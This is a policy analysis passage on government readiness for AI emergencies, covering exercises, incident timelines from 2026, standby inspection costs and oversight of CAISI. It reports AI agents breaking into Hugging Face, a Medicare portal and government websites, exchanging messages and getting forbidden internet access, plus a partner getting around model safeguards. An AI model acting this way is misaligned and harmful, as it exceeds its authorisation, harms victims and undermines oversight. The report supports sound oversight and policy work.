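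In every run of the exercise, at least some players wanted a plan for developing AI quickly during the attack, because they thought they would need it for defence. This complicates an escalation ladder, since in a real emergency one adviser might recommend halting a training run while another asked for more chips for a similar one. A draft halt order that exempts defensive work would need to define that work beforehand, or any developer could claim the exemption.

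These results deserve some caution because current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places across the four runs. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest, and in one run they outnumbered officials by 11 to one. Smith and colleagues also recorded the capabilities players wished for, which does not show that those capabilities would have helped. RAND planned to rerun the scenario with some of them available, which would be a better test.

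"Robot Insurgency" also begins after the dangerous agents have escaped, when it is too late to inspect the developer or pause its research. Other exercises focus on later stages or different threats. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a biological scenario called "Viral Uplift". Its proposals include monitoring how dangerous capabilities spread, improving biological early warning and strengthening counterintelligence.

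The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, simulated a crisis over artificial general intelligence in China. Its *Responding to the Unknown* recounts that participants, who played the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, among others, struggled to decide how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. Verification was also a problem in the made-up case, but an American developer can sign an access agreement, and the Chinese government is unlikely to.

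UK AISI worked with RAND Europe and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, on tabletop exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials in each session played cabinet ministers. They faced criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. FlowGPT had government backing, which was a useful complication because ministers may hesitate to restrict a product they have promoted.

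In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day scenario exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Participants came from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start addressing the most challenging scenarios immediately, partly because time may be short, but calls its findings preliminary.

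None of these exercises sent inspectors into a data centre or had engineers stop a real job. They have helped officials think about AI crises, but no public rehearsal has tested the time estimates in the fourteen-day scenario.

### Crimson Contagion and the faults that remained

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in 2019 through a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. The series began in January with a tabletop exercise inside the department and ended in August with a four-day functional exercise. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the August exercise involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. HuffPost reports that in the scenario, international tourists spread a new influenza that had begun in China,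 and planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

The exercise showed that HHS, which was supposed to lead the federal response, had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments. It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately, and the main federal disaster fund was probably unavailable for a pandemic. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) both sent briefings to the White House, so people were unsure whose were official. Federal participants did not know how to use Title I of the Defense Production Act to relieve shortages. The response to an AI emergency could suffer from most of these problems, particularly if CAISI and the NSA each briefed the president.

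Some faults became clear only in the discussion afterwards. Three of the 12 states reported confusion during the exercise over how the government would distribute vaccines and stockpiled supplies, but nearly all of them reported it at the review meeting.

HHS finished the report in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first US case of COVID-19. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), HHS officials said they had been too busy responding to the pandemic to address the findings, and FEMA officials gave a similar account. HuffPost, relaying a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons.

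Five months was too short to build factories for masks and vaccines, but long enough to decide which agency briefs the White House or to draft a funding request for Congress. Congress's first emergency package, worth $8.3 billion, became law on 6 March 2020, more than six weeks after the first confirmed case.

Many of the faults were also much older than Crimson Contagion. GAO identified 74 biological exercises involving several agencies between 2009 and 2019. It examined 19 reports from exercises and real outbreaks, which contained more than 500 findings. The most common problem involving more than one agency was coordinating the response, and it recurred throughout the decade. GAO could get detailed documentation for only 42 of the 74 exercises, in some cases because an agency had never written a report or could not find it. No group routinely compared results across agencies to find the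 causes of repeated failures.

### Do exercises improve real performance?

A 2017 review of research on health-emergency exercises, by Skryabina and colleagues, found that participants tended to gain knowledge and confidence, but found little evidence on whether they performed better in a real emergency. Good evidence is scarce partly because serious emergencies are rare and organisations that hold many exercises may be better managed anyway.

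The response to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing is often cited as a success, and practice probably helped, though it is hard to say how much. Three people died at the scene, but every injured person who reached a hospital alive survived. The city's emergency services and hospitals had practised for mass casualties, but Boston was also fortunate to have several major trauma centres nearby and doctors already working in a medical tent at the finish line.

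There is better evidence that exercises improve plans. Federal officials used lessons from anthrax exercises, among other sources, when they rewrote the main plan for biological incidents in 2017. In March 2020 they adapted a 2018 pandemic plan and added options for either HHS or FEMA to lead. The question of which agency should lead had come up in the Crimson Contagion exercise. They still made that change during the emergency, but they had a document to start from. For AI, it is reasonable to expect that officials will find missing authorities and wrong telephone numbers through exercises, and that they will benefit only if they fix these problems.

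### How to make exercises more useful

Scenario designers can include only events that they think of. Before July 2026, few tabletop exercises would have included a coordinated attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of AI agents. Organisers can reduce this weakness by borrowing from real incidents and by letting an independent team play the developer or the AI system, free to lie or change strategy. They should also sometimes make the warning false, because officials who find a rogue model in every exercise may learn to order a halt at every alarm.

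Attendance is another weakness, since busy senior officials tend to send deputies. Only seven of the 50 places in "Robot Insurgency" went to current or former senior government decision-makers. Deputies need the practice, because one of them may have to act in a real emergency, but an exercise without the Commerce Secretary cannot show whether they would sign an inspection order on incomplete evidence. RAND's two-hour format is a practical answer, particularly if organisers hold the exercise in the slot of a meeting that senior officials already attend. For longer exercises, organisers could bring senior officials in only for the decisions that require their signature.

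The hardest problem is getting people to fix the faults that exercises reveal. GAO recommended that four departments use a joint committee to set priorities for exercises and monitor the results. An equivalent committee for AI could keep one list of faults, each with an owner, a deadline and a cost, and have staff repeat the failed task a few months later. Setting aside money before the exercise would also help. A department with $2 million ready for repairs can replace faulty equipment the following week instead of asking for funds in the next annual budget.

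Participants also have to be willing to admit mistakes. The National Academies note that the United States has no standard method for reviewing emergencies and exercises, and that worries about liability discourage insightful reports. AI developers have particular reason to worry, since California is already suing OpenAI. The organisers could partly address this by writing a confidential account of who did what and a separate list of repairs that names no individual or company. Lawyers could not guarantee that the account would stay out of court, so the developer's staff might still hold back. The organisers could also record how long each task took, which does not depend on anyone's candour.

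## How quickly governments learned of real AI incidents and acted

Real incidents in 2026 provide some of the timings that no public exercise has recorded. The developer may be slow to notice a problem or to report it, and officials may then be slow to act. Test teams, draft orders and playbooks shorten only the delay in official action.

### The Mythos announcement and the June order

The US government reacted fastest to a model that had not yet harmed anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. According to Horizon, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about model security before its release, so some officials apparently had advance notice. Bessent met with the bank chiefs on the day of the announcement, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, joined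 meetings with Anthropic about how to respond.

Setting up a procedure took much longer. Executive Order 14409 followed one to two months after the announcement, and the first publicly known review under its testing framework, of OpenAI's Astra, came around the start of September. The White House was already talking to Anthropic, so the delay was not caused by a lack of information. David Sacks reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the order, which suggests that the government lacked leadership, or at least an office that could settle the argument.

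The US issued its export-control order on 12 June, within three days of Fable 5's release. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, gave the warning after finding a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied with the order.

The government took 18 days to lift the order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Some of that time was probably spent negotiating, and neither side described the technical changes that satisfied the government. Still, officials could impose a restriction much faster than they could decide it was safe to remove. The fourteen-day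 scenario allows only five days for testing, which may be too few for a team without standing access.

### The Hugging Face intrusion in July

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert during a test of hacking skills. On-call staff investigated and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found a more serious compromise and took the affected system offline, but testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

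The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face contained it without knowing who was responsible. In its public notice of 16 July, the company said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this on 21 July.

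Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) adds that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained inaccuracies but did not describe them. OpenAI's report later gave much the same dates.

The US government therefore learned of the attack from the victim within five days. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI opened an investigation. With a prepared procedure, the FBI could have passed the report to CAISI, whose staff could have asked the few developers capable of building such an agent to check their logs. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July anyway, so this might have saved about four days.

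A White House official said on 23 July that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. On 31 July the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

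The administration's wider response was slow, or at least hard to see. The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026) described the response as limited two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, although Trump had said he was looking at controls on AI. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials were working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc". The testing framework arrived in early August, but the White House had set that deadline before the attack.

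Some legislators thought officials lacked the authority to act. Within days of the disclosure, two members of the House, one from each party, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let officials order companies to disable dangerous models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident reaches White House; Lawmakers propose emergency kill switch*. This power would not have prevented the intrusion, which ended before any official knew which model to disable.

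Hugging Face's own investigators lacked access to a suitable model. Tom's Hardware reports that they tried to analyse the attack logs with two Anthropic models, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. They instead used GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A government with reduced-safeguard models on standby could have lent them one, and might have learned more about the attack by doing so.

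### The Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare case has the best public record, because a senator's request led the Australian government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct events. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records.

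OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach (counting both dates in Australian time) and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. The company attributed the delay between finding the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

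OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 a.m. to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia read it for almost 36 hours, until a daily check on Friday afternoon. Staff began confirming the flaw on Monday, and on Tuesday 15 September they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. A named contact on each side would have avoided the first day and a half of delay. The agency has a security centre that works around the clock, so the weekend delay probably happened because nobody had treated the email as urgent, rather than because of a shortage of staff.

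Even after staff confirmed the flaw, they rated the incident "low" in impact. That was defensible for a website of health statistics, but the case was unusual because an AI agent had broken in without anyone telling it to. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. The institute found out that day because an aide to the responsible minister asked whether the agency had involved the institute. A one-line rule to report any intrusion by an AI agent to the institute the same day would have removed most of that delay.

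The Australian government announced a taskforce on 24 September to look for gaps in the law and examine whether OpenAI had committed an offence. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had, and that ministers planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of the year. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's was none of these.

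### Intrusions during tests and the US government websites

The earliest of Anthropic's test intrusions happened in April. Officials may have heard about it sooner, but if they learned of it only from the company's announcement at the end of July, they found out three to four months after it happened. Google and Meta had confirmed similar problems by September, but CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* gives no dates for their cases.

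During the summer, OpenAI's agents made unexpected use of websites belonging to the US Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One agent tried and failed to break into an Education Department site, and another used login details it had found online to collect Census Bureau data that was already public. When OpenAI disclosed some of this on 25 September, it said it had notified the agencies "in recent weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

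The agencies found no sign of harm. It is more worrying that the main discoveries came from OpenAI's review and from Transluce, the outside research lab, which found traces on the open web. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice Department and at websites in five states, some of it not clearly OpenAI's, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). A rule requiring developers to report incidents would not help officials much if nobody knew which developer's agent was responsible. In such cases, officials need staff who can recognise an agent in their own website logs.

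Officials had reason to look for unintended intrusions into government systems by AI agents, because former officials had warned of them in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

### The intervals side by side

"Undated" marks events that press accounts mention without a usable date. "At most" means that officials may have learned or acted sooner.

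| Case | Began | Developer knew | Government knew | Early official step | Days from start to government | Days from government to step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Announced in April | Before the announcement | By the day of the announcement | Bank meeting that day, executive order on 2 June | 0 | 0 for the meeting, one to two months for the order |
| Fable 5 safeguards | Release on 9 June | By 12 June | By 12 June | Export-control order on 12 June | 3 at most | 3 at most |
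| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Attack by 16 July, OpenAI's role by 21 July | White House adviser briefed by 23 July | 5 at most for the attack, 10 at most for OpenAI's role | About 2 after OpenAI's announcement |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Portal offline on 15 September | 83 | 5 |
| Anthropic's test intrusions | From April | By the end of July | By the end of July | Undated | Three to four months at most for the earliest | Undated |
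| Google's test intrusions | Undated | By September | By September | Undated | Undated | Undated |
| US government websites | Summer | Undated | Weeks before 25 September | System checks, undated | Undated | Undated |

Where the dates are precise enough to tell, developers caused most of the delay. In the Medicare case, the portal went offline 88 days after the breach, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to recognise that the agents were its own, and announced this a day later.

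The fourteen-day scenario starts when a developer tells officials, so it leaves out that earlier time. If the count starts at OpenAI's email, Australia took the portal offline on day 5 and told the prime minister's office on day 9. A call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco was due on day 12, though Services Australia had already spoken to the company. The taskforce followed on day 14. The prepared government in the scenario would have confirmed a halt by day 11.

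In the scenario, an improvising government takes 23 days and a prepared one takes 11, not counting the developer's delay in reporting. If the developer first waits 29 days, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, the totals become 52 and 40. If a duty to notify makes it report within two days, they become 25 and 13. The duty saves 27 days and preparation saves 12, but both are needed to meet a fourteen-day deadline that starts when the developer learns of the incident.

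The 27 June alert at OpenAI came 14 days before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says the importance of the early signals became clear only in hindsight. A prepared government told of the alert that day could in theory have finished its response by 8 July, but no sensible rule would have sent inspectors to a company over one security alert in a test environment. More realistically, the alert could have led an embedded evaluator to phone and ask why the test was still running.

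None of these delays clearly came from a shortage of cleared staff, even though clearances take the longest to arrange. This is only weak evidence against preparing staff, because no government tried to do the work that would need them. None sent inspectors into OpenAI's data centres or ordered it to stop training. The June order to Anthropic was the closest to a severe step, but it covered only finished models. Most of the cases also involve hacking, which has a victim who may complain to the police, unlike automated research inside a company.

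The public record is also selective. The table includes only disclosed incidents, and OpenAI accounts for three of the seven rows partly because it searched its records and published some of the results. Fortune (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a German wiki and the company confirmed the attack only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

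Incidents with long delays are especially likely to be missing. If an incident on 19 June took 200 days to reach the government, officials would not hear of it until 5 January 2027. Australia may also look slower than the United States only because it released its emails. The phrase "in recent weeks" would still be accurate if American agencies had left OpenAI's warnings unread for just as long.

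### Did companies manage without the state?

The same events support a more favourable view of voluntary action. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself. OpenAI blocked the test that had led to it, and on 25 July, without a government order, it stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible. It also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). It published its technical report 36 days after its first announcement. A government inspector could not easily have searched billions of test and training runs, so without OpenAI's review, Australia might never have learned about the Medicare breach.

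In June, a government request was also enough to get OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. However, the request came soon after Commerce had cut off Anthropic's newest models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might bring an order.

This is a strong argument about containment. When a company's own systems misbehave, its engineers can nearly always stop them fastest, and a government that insisted on taking over could make things worse. The damage in these cases was also limited, so it would have been hard to use them to justify a large inspection force.

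The argument is much weaker for warnings, because voluntary disclosure let each company decide when to tell officials. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked, and Australia's prime minister told him it had taken "way too long". Even people who doubt the need for inspectors could support a reporting duty of the kind the Super Intelligence Force was considering, which would address this problem with little burden.

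Companies also had unusually good reasons to stop. OpenAI's agents had attacked its own infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's, and the model it shut down was a prototype it never intended to release. Stopping that model disrupted the company far less than stopping one that was doing much of its research would have. Meanwhile, OpenAI's commercial plans continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington that week to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model.

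Even a company that is willing to halt its models can miss one. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the family of internal models was shut down. On 29 July, they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. They had missed it even though they were looking for it, knew the cluster and had no reason to hide anything. An inspector who had accepted the first report would have confirmed an incomplete halt, which is a good reason to keep checking for longer than the two days that the fourteen-day scenario allows.

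## What readiness costs and who oversees it

Inspectors who keep checking a halted company for weeks need salaries, clearances and somewhere to work. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for all its work in fiscal 2026. Leaving the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples idle for a day and a half would cost more than that. A bigger budget could pay for standby capacity, but officials would then hold standing powers over a few very valuable companies, and someone would have to oversee how they used those powers.

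### What governments spend now

CAISI received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 resources closer to $15 million, because the centre is also spending a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years. Egan and colleagues note that agencies usually have to repay such loans in full within five years, so this one may reduce CAISI's later budgets.

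Britain spends far more on UK AISI than the United States spends on CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer includes the loan in CAISI's funding and reports that UK AISI gets almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a UK AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

CISA, the cybersecurity agency, is much larger than either. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for it in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The proposed increase of $77 million is alone almost eight times CAISI's appropriation. CISA has a far broader job, but the comparison suggests that CAISI's budget is small more because of the government's priorities than because federal money is short.

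Egan and colleagues proposed $59.2 million a year for CAISI in November 2025. This would fund 100 employees at about $342,000 each, including a $190,000 salary, benefits and overheads. Another $20 million would go to contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million to computing. The plan lists posts for specialists in hacking, biology and Chinese influence on models, but none specifically for engineers who can inspect a cluster. It would therefore do more for urgent testing than for on-site verification.

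Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. In June he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody could yet know the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### A standby force for about $40 million a year

The estimate below is for a modest American force that could test a model, inspect one developer and watch a halted run. Asterisks mark assumptions. The other unit costs come from Egan and colleagues' plan and from earlier sections' figures for experts' pay, clearances and computing.

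| Item | Basis | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 60* people at $342,000 | $20.5 million |
| Reserve of outside experts | 100* people, each with a $20,000* retainer and ten* days' paid training | $2.6 million |
| Security clearances | 160 at $5,000, renewed every five years* | $0.2 million |
| Classified computing | 100* chips at $40,000*, replaced every four years*, plus the same again for power and security* | $2 million |
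| Unclassified computing | Six* two-day research tests at about $110,000 | $0.7 million |
| Secure offices and laboratory space | Lump sum | $5 million* |
| Exercises and repairs | Lump sum | $4 million* |
| Contracts with outside evaluators and research centres | Lump sum | $5 million* |
| Total | | About $40 million |

About 30 of the permanent staff could keep six inspectors on duty around the clock for months, while the remaining 30 tested other developers' models. The whole force would cost four times CAISI's current appropriation and about half of what Britain spends on UK AISI.

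The total depends mostly on pay. Federal salaries are capped at $195,200 for most staff, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000, according to Mahmood. If Congress let the force pay $500,000, with the same overheads, the total would rise to about $73 million. Reserving 800 commercial chips all year, instead of using priority rights on a public supercomputer, would add another $20 million.

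A mistaken two-week halt of the example cluster would cost about $100 million in idle chips. The force would pay for itself if its evidence prevented one such halt every two and a half years. Mistaken halts will probably be rarer than that, so the case for the spending rests mainly on dangers whose cost is much harder to estimate.

More funding for testing would not guarantee that officials act on the results. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export-control order, but that its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision.

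### How readiness decays

A trained team starts losing people as soon as it forms. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Counting Collin Burns, whom the White House removed in April, the centre had three heads in about four months. If a fifth of a team leaves each year and the agency hires nobody, about half of the team remains after three years.

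Contact lists go out of date quickly. Suppose a government keeps two emergency contacts at each of six developers, and each person has a 25 per cent chance of changing jobs within a year. After six months, the chance that all 12 entries are still correct is 18 per cent.

Test suites become less useful as models improve. If one model solves 95 per cent of the tasks, testers can barely distinguish it from a much stronger successor, and they need harder tasks before the next release. Reservists' clearances can lapse while they work elsewhere. Legal powers also expire; the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 11 December.

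These losses are easy to overlook because nothing visibly fails until someone needs the capacity. An agency that treats preparation as a one-off project may therefore report the same readiness for years while its actual readiness falls.

### Checks that outsiders could verify

Emergency services and armed forces measure readiness by what their people can do within a given time. Under a widely used American standard for career fire departments, the first engine should reach a fire within four minutes of setting out on at least 90 per cent of calls. US military units rate their personnel, equipment and training separately, and a unit's overall rating is normally the lowest of these. Using the lowest rating would also suit AI emergencies, because a full team of evaluators can do little without a machine to run the model.

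Military commanders can adjust their unit's overall rating, which lets them add context but also lets them be too optimistic. An AI force should publish the measured result alongside any adjustment, or at least share both with cleared overseers. The targets below are suggestions based on the fourteen-day scenario.

| Check | Target | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble ten cleared people, chosen at random from the list, without notice | 48 hours | Commerce Department's inspector general |
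| Load an unfamiliar model on the reserve machines and finish a short standard test | 48 hours | A federally funded research centre that supplies the model |
| Reach the right person at each developer and cloud provider | 15 minutes, on 95 per cent of calls | Government Accountability Office (GAO), from call records |
| Find a training run that engineers have hidden in a working cluster | Five days | The engineers who hid it, with an outside observer |
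| Keep reservists' clearances and financial disclosures current | 90 per cent of members | Inspector general |
| Keep the hardest tests informative | Best available model scores below 80 per cent | Outside evaluators with clearances |
| Renew agreements and legal powers early | At least six months left on each | GAO |

Choosing the ten people at random prevents the agency from sending the same reliable few to every drill. Using an unfamiliar model matters because a team that has loaded one developer's model many times may still fail with software it has never seen. Overseers should also record failed attempts, or the average time will cover only successful drills.

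### How officials could misuse standing powers

A force that can enter a company's data centre could punish a developer through inspections that each look lawful. Anthropic's treatment in 2026 gives companies reason to worry about this. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) warns that Executive Order 14409 lets the administration help some companies and hurt others. The NSA's secret threshold and the government's say over early access both leave room for favouritism. Just Security describes the order as part of a wider pattern in which the executive uses broad discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and, where possible, the courts.

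Simple inspection records could expose some favouritism. If officials made four inspections in a year, choosing at random each time among six equally risky developers, the chance of all four falling on the same company would be 1 in 216. One developer may really be more dangerous than the others, but an inspector general who saw this pattern would know to ask for an explanation.

Officials could also use inspections for surveillance. Cloud records and model logs may include customers' names, questions and documents, which inspectors rarely need to confirm a halt. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticises NSPM-11 for replacing a Biden memorandum whose accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of others and set minimum safeguards. EPIC found no equivalent in the new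 memorandum. An inspection statute could limit officials to chip use, job records and staff interviews, and require a separate warrant for customer data.

The most serious abuse would be misuse of the models themselves. A reduced-safeguard model that can find flaws in hospital software can also find flaws in the computers of journalists or political opponents. A faction that controlled the government's copies might gain a capability nobody else could match. Splitting the decryption key between two agencies and sending a record of every use to an overseer outside both would make this harder, but would offer little protection if the same faction ran both agencies and the overseer.

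A less visible risk is that AI companies gain influence over the people who test their models. Testers rely on developers for models, engineers and sometimes computing, and many could later work for them. Some of CAISI's strongest supporters are companies whose models it tests, including OpenAI. Their support may well be sincere, but a centre that needs their help with its budget may hesitate to report a finding that would block a product launch. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests and its gutting of agencies undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI. Testers could guard against pressure by filing their draft findings with an inspector general before the developer sees them, so that any later softening can be detected.

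### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Public reports are one of the few ways outsiders can notice bias or careless testing. Unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that CAISI was instructed in June 2026 to stop issuing them, in a report that the Hindustan Times republished. A White House spokeswoman defended National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, one of the officials involved, but her quoted reply did not confirm or deny the instruction.

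A senator from the president's own party also objected. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that CAISI's public findings had helped companies avoid insecure Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's. He was responding to press reports, so his letter does not independently confirm the instruction. More than four months later, the Associated Press reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing.

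The silence makes CAISI's work hard to judge. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing or its findings stayed private.

Hickok makes a related criticism of EO 14409. The order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress or give GAO a role, and she argues that the public could not get the test criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. GAO can still audit many federal programmes without the president's invitation, and the intelligence committees can demand classified briefings. But members have to know what to ask for, and they cannot repeat classified answers to voters or outside experts.

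### Safeguards and their cost in speed

The prepared government in the fourteen-day scenario finishes in 11 days, so it can spend three days on safeguards. The delays below are estimates.

| Safeguard | What it does | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow statute | Limits orders to specified dangers and the mildest effective remedy | None on the day, though a new danger may fall outside it |
| Time limit | Ends an order after 14 days unless officials justify renewing it | Some staff time during the inspection |
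| Inspector general | Reviews records, complaints and the choice of companies | Almost none if the review comes afterwards |
| Report to the legislature | Informs committee leaders within 48 hours | An hour or two |
| Court approval | Has a judge check the evidence before officials act | About two days |
| Separation of testing from command | Makes evaluators sign their findings before the decision-maker can change them | About half a day |
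| Independent assessor | Has a second team check the results | About two days |

The response takes about 11 and a half days if the second team works alongside the first and a judge reviews the halt within 72 hours of its start. If officials instead waited for the second team, then wrote up the findings and then went to court, they would add four and a half days and miss the deadline.

American surveillance law already allows this kind of delayed approval. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise foreign-intelligence surveillance first and apply to a special court within seven days. The same approach would suit a short halt, because a company can restart from a checkpoint and claim compensation if the halt was a mistake. Copying model weights or reading customers' messages should require a judge's approval beforehand, because a later ruling cannot undo either.

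An independent assessor would require money and time. The Federation of American Scientists accepts this but considers it manageable, since existing research centres would do the work. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

Oversight bodies also need protection from the officials they oversee. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, and his administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications companies. The board had completed only three major investigations since 2021, according to Egan and colleagues. Its members served part-time, and it could not compel companies to hand over evidence. Its review of a 2023 breach at Microsoft took just under a year, but publicly faulted the company's security culture. Egan and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, with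 full-time members and subpoena powers, which would offer companies liability protection to encourage cooperation. Such a board would be harder to silence if it reported to Congress as well as the president.

A review deadline can also protect companies from indefinite delay. The proposed American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk. This protection is sensible, but if the government had too few testers, dangerous models could be released unexamined.

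### Bills to put CAISI on a statutory footing

CAISI exists by executive decision, so a president or commerce secretary can rename it, move it or close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved an amended version of the bill 29–0 in June 2026.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. Its director would join White House discussions of AI policy, could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council, and would decide whether to publish evaluations. The commerce secretary would report each year to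 two congressional committees on the budget, gaps in staffing and emerging capabilities.

These provisions would address some of the problems of 2026, particularly the pressure on publication. But the text gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the White House could still remove the director over a report it disliked. The law would also expire after five years.

Testing would remain voluntary, and the centre would have no power to regulate or enforce anything. The text also forbids any American government, federal or local, from using information that a developer gives the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. This protection should encourage developers to be open in normal times, but it could prevent officials from using a company's own records to justify a halt in an emergency. Government lawyers might argue that a temporary halt is not regulation,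 or that CAISI's test results are not information the company provided, but the developer would dispute both arguments in court. An exception for imminent catastrophic danger would be safer.

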